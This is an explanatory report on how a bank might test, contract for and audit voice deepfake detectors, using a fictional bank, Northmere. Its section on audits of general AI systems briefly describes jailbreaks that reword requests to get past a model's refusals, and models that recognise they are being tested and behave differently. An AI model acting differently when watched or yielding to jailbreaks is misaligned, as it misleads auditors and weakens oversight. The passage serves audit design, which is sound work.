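Steps 1 to 4 measure how the product handles attacks that already exist. Step 5 is included because a buyer rarely knows what data a vendor trained on. Whatever that data was, a version frozen on 1 March cannot have learned from a generator built after that date.

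### Keeping the version fixed

BitMind's detection system keeps changing as outside competitors contribute to it, so *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* ran all its benchmarks on one frozen production version. Northmere can ask for a frozen version of product A. The safest arrangement is a copy on the bank's own computers. If the vendor offers only a cloud service, the bank can send it the same 50 recordings every week and compare the scores. Most detectors give a file the same score each time, so a change suggests that the vendor has altered something. These recordings should not come from the test collection, since the vendor could keep them.

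Before scoring anything, the bank should also write down which files it will use, how it will choose the threshold, what result would make it reject the product, and how it will count files for which the product returns no score. If the call centre would let an unscored call through, a fake that gets no score counts as a miss.

### Setting the threshold on separate calls

Northmere chose the 0.7 threshold after seeing that it flagged 1% of 2,000 genuine calls. The bank can't use those calls to show that the false alarm rate is 1%, because it picked the threshold to produce that figure. It needs a second random sample of genuine calls. If product A flags 26 of 2,000 new calls at the same threshold, the bank should report a false alarm rate of 1.3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 1.9%.

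The bank should set each product's threshold so that it flags 1% of the genuine calls, and then compare miss rates. Setting the threshold this way requires no fakes, so it doesn't depend on which five tools the staff knew. Comparing the products at their vendors' default thresholds would be unfair. In ASVspoof 5, for example, system T45 ranked recordings slightly better than system T27 but accepted every fake at the organisers' threshold.

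The 1% target should depend on how many alarms the call centre can check. If Northmere takes 10,000 calls a day and an agent needs five minutes to check an alarm by calling the customer back, a 1% rate creates more than eight hours of work a day. A 0.1% rate creates less than one hour, but the stricter threshold lets more fakes through. Berisha and colleagues recommend thresholds specific to each setting that change over time, with regular recalibration. For the bank, that means repeating this step whenever its phone system or its customers change.

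### Scoring once

If a vendor sees its result, adjusts the product and asks for another run, the test collection gradually becomes training data. Even without such adjustment, taking the best of several attempts makes the product look better than it is. Suppose a vendor submits ten versions that all have a true miss rate of 8%, and each measured rate has a standard error of two percentage points. If the errors in those measurements are independent, the lowest of the ten rates will be about 5% on average. Errors on the same files are usually related, so the real effect would be smaller, but it would still favour the vendor who tries most often.

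Sometimes a second run is unavoidable, for example when a faulty cable ruins the first. The bank should then report both runs and the reason for the second. If a vendor fixes a real defect, the bank should test the new version on files the vendor has not seen.

### How many alarms will be right

In the DFDC, Dolhansky and colleagues allowed for the rarity of fakes in real traffic by giving false alarms extra weight, because a test set with a realistic share of fakes would have been impractically large. If traffic contains *x* genuine files for every fake and the test set contains *y*, their formula is

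weighted precision = fakes caught ÷ (fakes caught + α × genuine files flagged), where α = *x* ÷ *y*.

Northmere's original collection had four genuine calls for every fake. If one call in 1,000 is fake, *x* is 999 and α is about 250. At the 0.7 threshold, product A caught 450 fakes and flagged 20 genuine calls, so its weighted precision is 450 ÷ (450 + 250 × 20), or about 8%. The prevalence formula gave the same figure for 90% detection and 1% false alarms, but a buyer can calculate it this way directly from the counts in a test report.

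When Dolhansky and colleagues plotted their results with α at 100, precision fell steeply as the detectors caught more fakes. They thought real traffic might contain fewer than one deepfake per million videos. At that prevalence, a detector with product A's error rates would raise about 11,000 false alarms for each deepfake it caught.

A detector with 8% precision can still be useful. Its alarm raises the chance that a call is fake from 0.1% to 8%, or about 80 times, which justifies calling the customer back but not freezing the account. Berisha and colleagues similarly advise using detectors to flag calls for further checks, and not as the main barrier in high-stakes decisions.

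If Northmere wants half its alarms to be right while catching 90% of the fakes, the false alarm rate must fall to about 0.09%. To show that the rate is no higher than this, the bank would need about 3,300 genuine calls with no false alarms. Customers would also have to confirm that the calls were genuine, because one unnoticed fake in 1,000 would put even a perfect detector's measured rate above the limit.

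Precision is a poor measure for noticing that a detector has started missing more fakes. If product A's miss rate rose from 10% to 18%, its precision would fall only from 8.3% to 7.6%, because most of the items it flags are false alarms either way.

### How malware researchers learned to test by date

Researchers who study malicious software ran into the problem of new attacks earlier. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and used them to re-examine two well-known classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (*P*) with the share of malicious apps caught (*R*):

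F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

Many earlier studies mixed apps from all years and split them at random into training and test sets. A classifier could then be trained on one member of a malware family and tested on its close relatives, even if the family had appeared after a real product would have been trained.

| How the apps were divided | Drebin, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
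| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles what a customer would experience, and it has the lowest scores. Pendlebury and colleagues concluded that a realistic test needs training files that are all older than the test files, harmless and malicious files from the same period, and a share of malicious files close to the real one. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious.

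Each new batch of fakes needs genuine calls from the same weeks, a rule that is easy to overlook. An app that uses a recently introduced Android function must be recent, so if only the harmless apps are recent, a classifier can separate them from the malicious ones by age. Northmere would make the same mistake if it compared new fakes with genuine calls from before a change of telephone supplier.

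To compare classifiers over time, Pendlebury and colleagues scored each one month by month and calculated the area under the resulting curve. With scores *f*₁ to *f*ₙ for *n* months, this area is

AUT = [(*f*₁ + *f*₂) ÷ 2 + (*f*₂ + *f*₃) ÷ 2 + … + (*f*ₙ₋₁ + *f*ₙ) ÷ 2] ÷ (*n* − 1).

Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep-learning classifier. Drebin and the deep-learning classifier had looked about equally good with a random split. Drebin was ahead for the first few months after training, so a buyer who stopped testing then would have chosen the product that did worse over the two years.

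Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, extended the work to 259,230 Android apps over five years and again found that performance could fall by up to half under realistic conditions. They also examined malicious Windows programs and PDF files, where the change over time was smaller. Regular retraining and retuning helped keep performance stable. How fast a detector ages therefore depends on what it detects, so Northmere cannot use the Android figures to predict how fast product A will age.

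The malware researchers also had more data than the bank has. Their collection had more than 1,000 dated apps for almost every month, including roughly 100 malicious ones, while Northmere may find only a handful of new voice generators in half a year.

### Do newer generators defeat older detectors?

Several groups have since taken generators' release dates into account when testing deepfake detectors. *AI-GenBench* (2025) orders 36 image generators by release date, trains detectors on the earlier ones and tests them on the later ones. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) explains that the usual test, on generators left out of training, ignores when they appeared. That test may train a detector on recent generators and test it on an old one, but a buyer needs to know how a detector trained on older generators performs on newer ones.

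*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) grouped 67 image generators by release date. Two of the detection methods it compared were almost equal on generators from 2022 or earlier, with AUCs of 99.30% and 99.18%. On generators from 2026, their AUCs fell to 92.39% and 78.78%. A buyer who tested only on the older generators would have had no reason to prefer either method.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested fixed detectors on images from a three-year period. The test set contained 10,866 AI-generated images that X users had identified in Community Notes and the same number of real images posted with misleading captions. The detector RINE missed 25% of the fakes from early 2023 and 61% of those from late 2025. The miss rate of another detector, BFree, rose from 29% to 58%. False alarm rates stayed fairly stable. The images are sorted by period, not by generator, so some of the later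 fakes may come from old tools. Changes in what people chose to post could also have contributed to the higher miss rates.

If a bank's detector aged in this way, more fraudsters would get through, but agents would see about as many false alarms as before. The bank therefore couldn't detect the decline by tracking false alarms.

For speech, Berisha and colleagues regrouped the results of Kwok and colleagues by each generator's release year. With nearly every kind of genuine speech, equal error rates were fairly low for generators from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022 and much higher for 2024. Results also varied most among the 2024 generators. But the fakes came from many collections, so differences in how people made and processed the files may explain part of the rise.

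*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) argues that a generator's age does not in itself make a detector's probabilities less reliable. It tested a detector on 21 generators from 2016 to 2024. The detector was somewhat less competent on newer generators, with a correlation of −0.30 between competence and release date. Its probabilities were also less reliable on newer generators, but that correlation fell from 0.30 to 0.01 after the analysis accounted for competence. Among face-swap tools, on which the detector was competent, its probabilities stayed reliable for releases from 2016 to 2023.

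With only 21 generators, correlations of 0.30 could be due to chance, and a real correlation could also be missed. The argument is still plausible, since MaryTTS was the hardest attack for many entries in ASVspoof 5 despite its age. Northmere can still test by date, because it uses release dates to identify what the vendor cannot have trained on, which doesn't require every new generator to be harder.

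### Northmere's second test

Northmere has used the MNW list to widen its collection to 40 generators, all released before the freeze date of 1 March. It makes 50 fakes with each generator and finds that product A misses 2% of the fakes and product B misses 5%. In September it repeats the test on the same frozen versions of both products, using eight generators released since March. Product A now misses 18% and product B 9%, so the ranking has reversed.

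Which product misses fewer fakes overall depends on the share *u* of future fakes that come from newer generators. Product A's miss rate is 2% + 16% × *u*, and product B's is 5% + 4% × *u*, so product A is better only if *u* is below 25%. If 40% of the fakes come from newer generators, product A misses 8.4% and product B misses 6.6%.

The averages look decisive, with 72 misses against 36 out of 400 fakes. The results for each generator are less so.

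| Fakes missed, of 50 | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | N5 | N6 | N7 | N8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 72 |
| Product B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 36 |

Product A did better on five of the eight generators, and product B's lead comes almost entirely from N7 and N8. If the bank treated the files as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference between the miss rates would run from about 4 to 14 percentage points in product B's favour. If it treats the eight generators as a sample of new generators in general, the interval runs from 11 points in product A's favour to 29 in product B's. That interval is itself rough, because there are so few generators and their results are so uneven. To reduce the margin to five points either way, Northmere would need about 90 new generators, or fewer if the results for the others varied less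 than these.

The bank has firmer evidence about the older generators. If the difference between the products has a standard deviation of six points across the 40 tools, the interval for product A's three-point lead runs from about one to five points.

Eight generators are too few to show which product will do better on average against new tools, but the test does show that N8 defeats product A. Product A missed 40 of the 50 N8 fakes, so its true miss rate for fakes made that way is probably between 67% and 89%. Product B's worst miss rate was 18%. A bank that worries mainly about determined fraudsters therefore has good reason to prefer product B, though by the same formula as before, up to 31% of new generators could still defeat it.

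The volunteers or the phone line may also have changed between March and September. As with repeated red-team exercises, the bank can check for this by making some new fakes with ten of the older tools. If product A still misses about 2% of those, the new generators probably caused the rise.

The generators' release dates also need checking. Microsoft lists release dates for the generators in MNW but warns that some may be wrong. A vendor may have had early access to a tool, and a tool with a new name may be an old one with small changes. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* merged versions of the same model before counting its generators, and a buyer should do the same. If N1 to N5 all use a vocoder from 2020, the bank has learned little from them about new technology.

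Many buyers cannot wait six months before signing. They can instead ask each vendor for the version it was selling six months or a year ago and test it on the generators released since. They will not be using that version, but its results show how well the vendor's earlier work handles newer generators. A vendor that cannot supply an old version may also be unable to restore one after a bad update.

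### Testing the updated version as well

By September, the vendor will probably have updated product A. Northmere should test both the frozen version and the current one, because the two tests give different information. The miss rates below are invented.

| Version of product A | 40 older generators | 8 newer generators |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen on 1 March | 2% | 18% |
| Current in September | 4% | 5% |

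The update has greatly improved detection of the newer fakes. The vendor may have trained on all eight generators, which is what a customer pays it to do. But the 5% does not predict how the September version will handle generators released in October. The 18% that the March version missed on generators released after March is a better guide.

The update also doubled the miss rate on older generators, which fraudsters can still use. In its programme for forensic examiners, NIST calls for periodic tests against new threats and for regression tests after every software update, which check that the product still does what it did before. The bank can keep its older fakes for the regression tests.

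Between tests, the bank could look for signs that fakes are becoming unfamiliar to its detector. Wang and colleagues compared the numerical features that a detector extracts from new fakes with those from a reference set. The distance between them was generally greater for newer speech generators, even with a large detector that had an equal error rate of 0% on all 12 generators in one experiment. The bank can use this distance to decide when to test again, but not to estimate how many fakes it is missing. Measuring the distance also requires fakes that somebody has already identified.

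### The US rule for federal agencies

The US government has written many of these ideas into its purchasing rules for federal agencies, in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). This memorandum, known as M-25-22, comes from the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts that an agency renews or extends after that date. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products, such as word processors, in which AI is only one component.

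Its wording ranges from duties to suggestions, so a buyer who borrows from it should note which is which.

| Subject | What the memorandum says | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Before award | Test the proposed product | Must, as far as practicable |
| After award | Contract lets the agency monitor and evaluate regularly, for example quarterly or twice a year | Must, where applicable |
| Choice of data | Agency defines the data for its independent evaluations | Must |
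| Nature of data | Vendor has no access to them, and they are as similar as possible to the data in use | Should |
| New versions | Vendor meets performance standards before release, or returns to the previous version | Encouraged |
| Ending use | Agency sets criteria for retiring the system | Should, where practicable |

Vendors must give agencies the access and time they need for an independent evaluation. An agency may let the vendor run the test instead, but it must watch closely and require results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable. Contracts also must not prevent an agency from sharing test results internally. This does not give the agency a right to publish them, so it could still sign the kind of contract that kept the product names out of Deepfake-Eval-2024.

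The memorandum still appears to be in force. OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), a policy database entry dated 3 July 2026, lists it as active. Some contracts now have further terms. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes a clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 from the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government. The clause lets the government run its own automated assessments of a large language model and suspend its use at any time. The contractor must report within seven days any material change that worsens the model's performance. These terms concern language models, so they would not normally cover a voice detector, but a buyer could ask for the same notice.

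None of this binds a private bank, though Northmere could copy most of it. For a detector, the weak point is the advice to test on data as similar as possible to the data encountered in use. This works well for genuine calls, but for fakes it leads an agency to collect the attacks it faces today, and a product can pass on those and still fail on next year's. The memorandum's testing terms do not call for agencies to add attacks that appear after the contract begins.

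Regular retesting partly closes this gap, provided that each test includes new generators. If, as assumed earlier, 4% of the fraud that still uses tested tools moves to untested ones each month, 22% of fakes come from untested tools after six months without a new test. With quarterly tests, the share reaches only 12% before the next test. Both figures assume that the bank finds every new tool that fraudsters use, which it will not. Even with quarterly tests, a fraudster who finds a working tool the day after a test may have three months to use it.

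### Terms for Northmere's contract

A contract has to set consequences for test results, and it is easy to choose a bad rule when the test includes few new generators. Suppose Northmere tested product A on eight new generators and could cancel if any one of them defeated it, meaning that more than half of that generator's fakes got through. If only 6% of all new generators would defeat product A, the bank could still cancel after 39% of its tests. Requiring at least two defeats would reduce that to 8%, but a much weaker detector, which 25% of new generators defeat, would then avoid cancellation in 37% of the tests.

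It makes sense to attach a mild consequence to one defeat and a severe one to several. Northmere might propose the following.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Notice | The vendor announces each new version 30 days ahead and keeps the previous one available for a year |
| Testing | The bank may test any version every quarter, with files and testers of its choice, and may share the results with other banks |
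| False alarms | If a version flags more than 30 of 2,000 fresh genuine calls at the agreed threshold, the vendor must correct it |
| One new generator defeats the product | The vendor has 60 days to improve detection of that generator |
| Two or more do so in the same test | The bank may leave without penalty |
| An update makes results on older generators clearly worse | The bank may return to the previous version |
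| Renewal | Depends on all the tests of the past year together |

The limit of 30 false alarms allows for chance, since a product with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would exceed it in only about one test in 100. For the renewal decision, a year of quarterly tests could cover about 32 new generators, which supports a much firmer judgement than the eight in a single test.

Returning to a previous version can undo improvements. In the example, the March version of product A is better on older generators but misses 18% of the newer fakes, while the September version misses 5%. If more than about 13% of the bank's attackers use the newer tools, the bank should keep the update and ask the vendor to restore performance on older generators.

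To improve detection of N8, the vendor needs fakes made with N8, but the bank cannot use any test file it hands over to check the repair. Northmere can make 500 more fakes with the tool, give the vendor 400 and keep 100 for the test. It should use different voices and scripts in the two groups, so that the vendor cannot pass by learning to recognise a speaker. Training on the 400 fakes may also improve detection of tools the vendor has not received. When Wang and colleagues retrained their largest detector on eight hours of fakes from one batch of generators, its equal error rate on the next batch fell from 6.42% to 1.52%. Those detectors were trained and tested on speech from the same public collection, so a vendor working from a bank's samples may do less well on the next new tool.

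## What a third-party audit can conclude

Northmere's contract lets it test product A every quarter, but the people who run those tests work for the managers who chose the product. An insurer or regulator may want a report from someone with no stake in the result, and a smaller bank may have nobody who can run such a test. An outside auditor can solve both problems. But the auditor's test collection is also assembled by particular people and closed on a particular date, so it can't include fakes from generators that haven't been built yet.

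### Independence and coverage

An auditor is independent of the vendor if the vendor cannot choose the test files, see them in advance or suppress a bad result. A vendor that commissions three honest tests and shows customers only the best one can still mislead them. A buyer should therefore ask for the results of every outside test of the product in the past year.

The auditor's independence from the buyer matters mostly to others who rely on the report. Northmere's managers would look foolish if product A failed soon after they bought it, which gives them a reason to set the auditor a narrow question or supply easy files. The insurer should find out who wrote the auditor's instructions.

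If Northmere gives an independent auditor only its original 2,500 files, the auditor can confirm the bank's arithmetic but will learn nothing new about future attacks. To learn more, the auditor has to test generators that the bank has not tried. Suppose the bank has tested 40 generators and the auditor tests 30, including 12 that the bank also tested. Together they have tested 58 different generators. If none of these defeats the detector, the 95% upper limit on the share of generators that would defeat it falls from 7.2% to 5.0%.

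The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many generators both of them missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked ones in a second catch. The same calculation for two independently made lists is

total generators ≈ bank's list × auditor's list ÷ generators on both lists.

The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100 generators. The two lists together cover 58, so about 42 were on neither. The true number is probably higher, because the bank and the auditor both tend to pick well-known tools, which makes their lists overlap more than independent ones would. The estimate also leaves out every generator released later.

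### What a pass under ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers

Laboratories have long certified face and fingerprint checks against listed attacks. A presentation attack is an attempt to fool a biometric sensor, for example with a printed photo, a mask or an artificial fingerprint. ISO's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 30107-3, is the standard for testing defences against such attacks. It covers how to measure and report the defences' performance, and classifies known attack types.

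The standard defines the miss rate, or "attack presentation classification error rate", for one species of attack at a time. A species is everything made by one production method, such as fake fingerprints from the same material. A further measure uses the rate for the most successful species available to an attacker with given knowledge, skill and resources. These definitions prevent a laboratory from hiding a serious weakness by averaging across species.

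ISO gives an example with ten species. One system catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an average of 90%. Another catches 85% of the attacks from each species. As in the earlier comparison of products A and B, the system with the higher average is less secure, unless the operator can stop attackers from using the tenth species.

In a letter for iBeta, a US laboratory with NIST accreditation for this standard, Borgstrom (2025) confirms that a face-recognition device made by Iris ID complied with Level 1, the lowest of iBeta's three levels. The letter identifies the device, the software version and the test dates, 15 to 25 July 2025. The testers made their fakes using only simple, readily available methods, although the people they imitated supplied good photos and videos. They limited each kind of attack to eight hours or 150 attempts, and none of the 900 attacks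 succeeded.

At 150 attempts per kind, 900 attacks cover six kinds of attack. If all 150 attempts of one kind fail, the 95% upper limit on the device's miss rate for that kind is about 2%. But if the six kinds are treated as a sample of simple attacks in general, the sample size is six, and up to 39% of such kinds could still defeat the device. The 39% figure is valid only if the laboratory picked the six at random, which is unlikely. It probably picked the most common ones, so the pass is better evidence about common attacks than about unusual ones.

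The letter also omits the false alarm rate, which is in the full report. A device that classified everyone as fake would have stopped all 900 attacks too, so a buyer needs the full report before drawing any conclusion from the 0% result.

ISO warns that error rates for one set of attacks cannot be assumed to hold for another, that a second laboratory may not reproduce them, and that even slight changes to hardware or software could make earlier measurements useless. For fingerprints, it says that current materials alone could yield tens of thousands of attack species. A proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still would not carry over to new materials.

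The ISO standard covers only attacks at the sensor and excludes any assessment of the whole system's security. Feeding a fake video directly into the software, bypassing the camera, is an injection attack. A European specification, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), covers those attacks and leaves presentation attacks to the ISO standard. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), an international standard should follow in 2027. Northmere faces a similar division, because a caller can play a fake through a loudspeaker or feed it straight into the phone. The system that Delgado and colleagues preferred caught noticeably fewer of the loudspeaker fakes, so a certificate for one route would be poor evidence about the other.

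The lists of attacks used in audits grow over time. Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness* reports that iBeta designed its Level 3 test partly in response to AI-generated faces. The test includes custom-made, highly realistic masks, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*. A device that passed only Level 1 in 2025 has not been through this test, but its vendor can still truthfully call it certified.

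An independent US test found large differences between systems that check whether a live person is in front of the camera. A Maryland laboratory assessed 18 of these systems for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 systems that ask nothing of the user met the required miss rate, compared with three of the six that ask for some action. The article does not say which systems had ISO certificates, so the results cannot show how well a certificate predicts performance elsewhere.

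The department kept the systems anonymous, but Paravision and Idemia identified their own entries after doing well. Vendors with poor results had no reason to do the same. A buyer who follows the announcements learns of some systems that did well but cannot tell whether a vendor that announced nothing failed or never took part.

### The UK framework and its missing results

On 5 February 2026, the UK Government announced a broader framework for assessing all types of deepfake detector by consistent standards. It planned to test leading products against threats such as sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, and then set expectations for industry. According to the UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, the Home Office runs the work with other departments and the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research.

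Jess Phillips, then a Home Office minister, listed the criteria in a written answer to Parliament. They include false alarm and miss rates, resistance to adversarial attacks, and how usable a tool is for investigators with large volumes of material. Phillips (2026), in *Disinformation*, says success will mean clear, comparable measures that help officials decide what to buy. In another answer the same day, Phillips said the government would not publish the framework, because adversaries could use it to get around defences.

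The government does not appear to have published any results from its detector tests by early December 2026. On 1 December, Mortimer (2026) reported in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that ministers had turned down a proposed ban because there is no "reliable" way to tell what is real online. That argument was about legislation, and a buyer can't infer from it how particular products performed in the government's tests. A detector that is too unreliable to support a criminal charge can still be reliable enough to justify calling a customer back.

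Keeping the test files secret makes sense, but keeping the whole framework secret makes things harder for private buyers. If a vendor told Northmere that product A had done well in the government's tests, the bank could not check whether the tests included telephone speech or any generator from the past year. The government could publish the number of generators, their release dates and the results for each type of use without releasing any test files.

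The Home Office's 2024 challenge shows why those details matter. It drew 17 submissions, and the organisers later concluded that data closer to real operations would have helped, according to the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*. The live event in January 2026 gave 16 teams five scenarios, each with its own data released at a different time, according to Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on*. This was probably closer to real work.

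### Three views of what an audit should be

People who buy for many users tend to want a fixed test. Phillips's "clear, comparable performance metrics" require testing every product on the same files under the same rules. A police force without a laboratory can then choose a product from a table of results, and no vendor can choose a test that favors its own product. A buyer's own test rarely offers these advantages to anyone else.

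But a fixed test gets easier as vendors learn what is in it, and small differences between the top systems may not carry over to other material, as the ASVspoof 5 systems showed. The US Department of Homeland Security is already moving away from a single fixed round. Its next round adds deepfake detection, harder data and recurring tests, and it plans to name products in the round after that (Singal, 2026, *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*).

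People who study attacks professionally often see an audit as a never-ending contest. "It just keeps escalating," iBeta's Evan Call told Biometric Update. NIST takes a similar position in its programme for forensic examiners, where it also wants detectors trained on older fakes to be tested on both older and newer ones. Phillips also promised continued evaluation against emerging techniques, so the Home Office evidently wants the test to be updated as well as to produce comparable results.

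Testing against the newest attacks makes it harder to compare products tested at different times. If an auditor tests product A in March and product B in September, each against the newest attacks, a lower miss rate for A may only mean that March's attacks were easier. Repeating some old attacks each time helps, but leaves less of the budget for new ones. An updated test can also miss problems unrelated to the age of its attacks. NIST's guidelines rely on the AUC and similar measures, which would not reveal the calibration failure that Zhou and Wang found.

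Auditors who examine organisations as well as products look at how quickly the developer finds and fixes new attacks. They start from the fact that no list of attacks stays complete. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper from the non-profit institute AVERI, Brundage and colleagues include a developer's practices in what an auditor should evaluate, along with its systems. For a detector, the effect of speed is easy to calculate:

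working attacks at any time = new working attacks per year × average years each one lasts.

Operations researchers call this Little's law, and it holds for long-run averages. Suppose six new generators a year defeat product A, and the vendor takes an average of 60 days to discover each one and 30 more to fix it. Then an average of 1.5 generators can defeat the product at any given time. Halving the repair time lowers this to 1.2, and halving the discovery time lowers it to 1.0. An auditor who asks only how fast the vendor repairs known faults therefore misses the discovery time, which is the larger part of the delay.

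Vendors also tend to measure repair time from the first customer report, not from the generator's release. If a generator comes out on 1 April, a customer reports it on 10 September and the vendor fixes the detector by 30 September, the vendor can claim a repair time of 20 days, even though fraudsters had 182 days to use the generator. Attacks that nobody reports never enter the record. An auditor can get a better measurement by making fakes with an obscure new tool, sending them through a customer's normal traffic with permission, and timing how long the vendor takes to notice.

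A fast vendor may still sell a poor detector that needs constant repair, so this examination cannot replace a product test. For Northmere's first purchase, a fixed test would probably be the most useful of the three, because the bank has to choose between products. At renewal, the bank already knows how product A performs on its calls, so the vendor's record of finding new attacks deserves more weight.

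### Audits of general AI systems

Developers of general AI models train them to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. Auditors test these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers anyway. If a safeguard blocks 990 of 1,000 known jailbreaks, auditors learn only how it performs against those 1,000, and a determined user will keep rewording a request until something works. A model that refuses everything would block every jailbreak, so an audit also has to report how often the safeguard blocks harmless requests.

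The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on the auditor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access to a model's internal workings, such as its weights, permits stronger attacks and lets the auditor retrain the model to see what it can be made to do. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its code, data and internal test results.

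Their argument applies well to detectors. An auditor with product A's weights can calculate which small changes to a fake lower its score the most, so a failed attack is stronger evidence that the detector is robust. An auditor who can search the training data can find out whether the vendor trained on a public benchmark, which a buyer can only suspect. The vendor can fairly object that stolen weights would help fraudsters make the same calculation, but it could let the auditor work at the vendor's premises. Even an auditor with full access cannot know what next year's generators will produce.

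Access also depends on who has the power to demand it. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation and found that their designs vary greatly. They concluded that audits are unlikely to make AI developers accountable without sustained attention to the institutions around them. Northmere can refuse to buy product A if the vendor turns its auditor away. Someone harmed by an AI system that another company uses has no contract to refuse and depends on regulators or on auditors with legal rights of access.

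The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology treats third-party assurance as a market in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) and considers how government might support the quality of that assurance. Quality needs support because customers have trouble judging it. If they see only "pass", they can't tell a careful auditor from a lenient one, and the lenient one is cheaper.

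Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of the leading developers' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four assurance levels, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that would withstand deception. The level shows how hard the auditor looked, much as iBeta's levels show how sophisticated the attacks were. Even at a higher level, the attacks tried are not a random sample of future ones.

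The comparison with detectors is imperfect in several ways. Every file in a detector test has a correct answer, because a recording either came from a generator or did not. But experts have to judge whether a model's answer would really help somebody build a weapon, so two auditors may count different numbers of failures in the same transcripts.

A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so a clean result for a general model is open to doubt. This concern hardly applies to product A, because most detectors give a file the same score no matter who sends it.

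A developer that runs a general model on its own servers and keeps records has an advantage over a bank, because it can search past conversations for a newly discovered jailbreak and block it for every user at once. Northmere has recordings of its calls, but it cannot tell a successful fake from any other customer until somebody complains. An auditor may therefore learn more about a hosted model than about a detector by examining how fast the developer finds and fixes attacks. The developer loses this advantage once it releases the weights, because people can keep using the old version or remove its safeguards by further training.

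The harm from a single failure also differs. Northmere can plan for a 5% miss rate and limit the size of transfers. If one successful jailbreak could contribute to mass casualties, the auditor should report how much skill and time the first success took, rather than an average over many attempts.

### What an audit report should state

The iBeta letter is a useful model because it includes several details that accuracy claims often lack. The table compares the letter with what a bank should ask for.

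| Item | Letter on the Iris ID device | Report on a voice-clone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Device and software version | Version, threshold and freeze date |
| Origin and dates of samples | Test dates; cooperative subjects | Who made or collected the files, when, and on which phone lines |
| Attacks covered | Simple methods, not named | Every generator, its release date and its own miss rate |
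| Attacker effort | Up to eight hours or 150 attempts per kind of attack | People, hours, attempts, access and feedback |
| False alarms | In the full report | Rate at the same threshold, and how many files got no score |
| Expiry date | None | A date, and any event that ends the conclusion sooner |

Some vendors will object to naming every generator, since fraudsters could read the list and use a generator that isn't on it. The auditor can give the full list to customers in confidence and publish only the number of generators and their range of release dates.

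The expiry date should depend on how fast attackers change tools. In the earlier example, about 12% of fakes came from untested tools three months after a test, so a bank that can tolerate at most 12% needs an expiry date three months after the test. Auditors should state the rate they assume in the report so that readers can substitute their own.

Here is a conclusion that an auditor could sign for product A, with invented figures that continue Northmere's example.

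The auditor tested the September 2026 version of product A on Northmere's phone lines from 7 to 18 September. At a threshold set on separate calls, the product flagged 24 of 2,000 genuine calls picked at random from August (1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 1.8%). Volunteers made 50 fakes with each of 48 generators. The product missed 4% of the fakes from the 40 generators released before 1 March, 5% of those from the eight released between March and August, and 24% of those from the most successful generator. The vendor may have trained this version on all 48 generators. The version frozen on 1 March, which could not have been trained on the eight newer ones, missed 18% of their fakes, and one of the eight defeated it. In April, ten red teams attacked the March version for four weeks, with up to 500 attempts each and a verdict after every call, and none found a method that worked reliably.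 They have not attacked the September version. These results support using an alarm from product A as a reason to call the customer back, but not relying on the product as the only check on a transfer or predicting its miss rate on generators released after August 2026. This conclusion expires on 18 December 2026, or earlier if the vendor changes the version or the bank changes its phone system.
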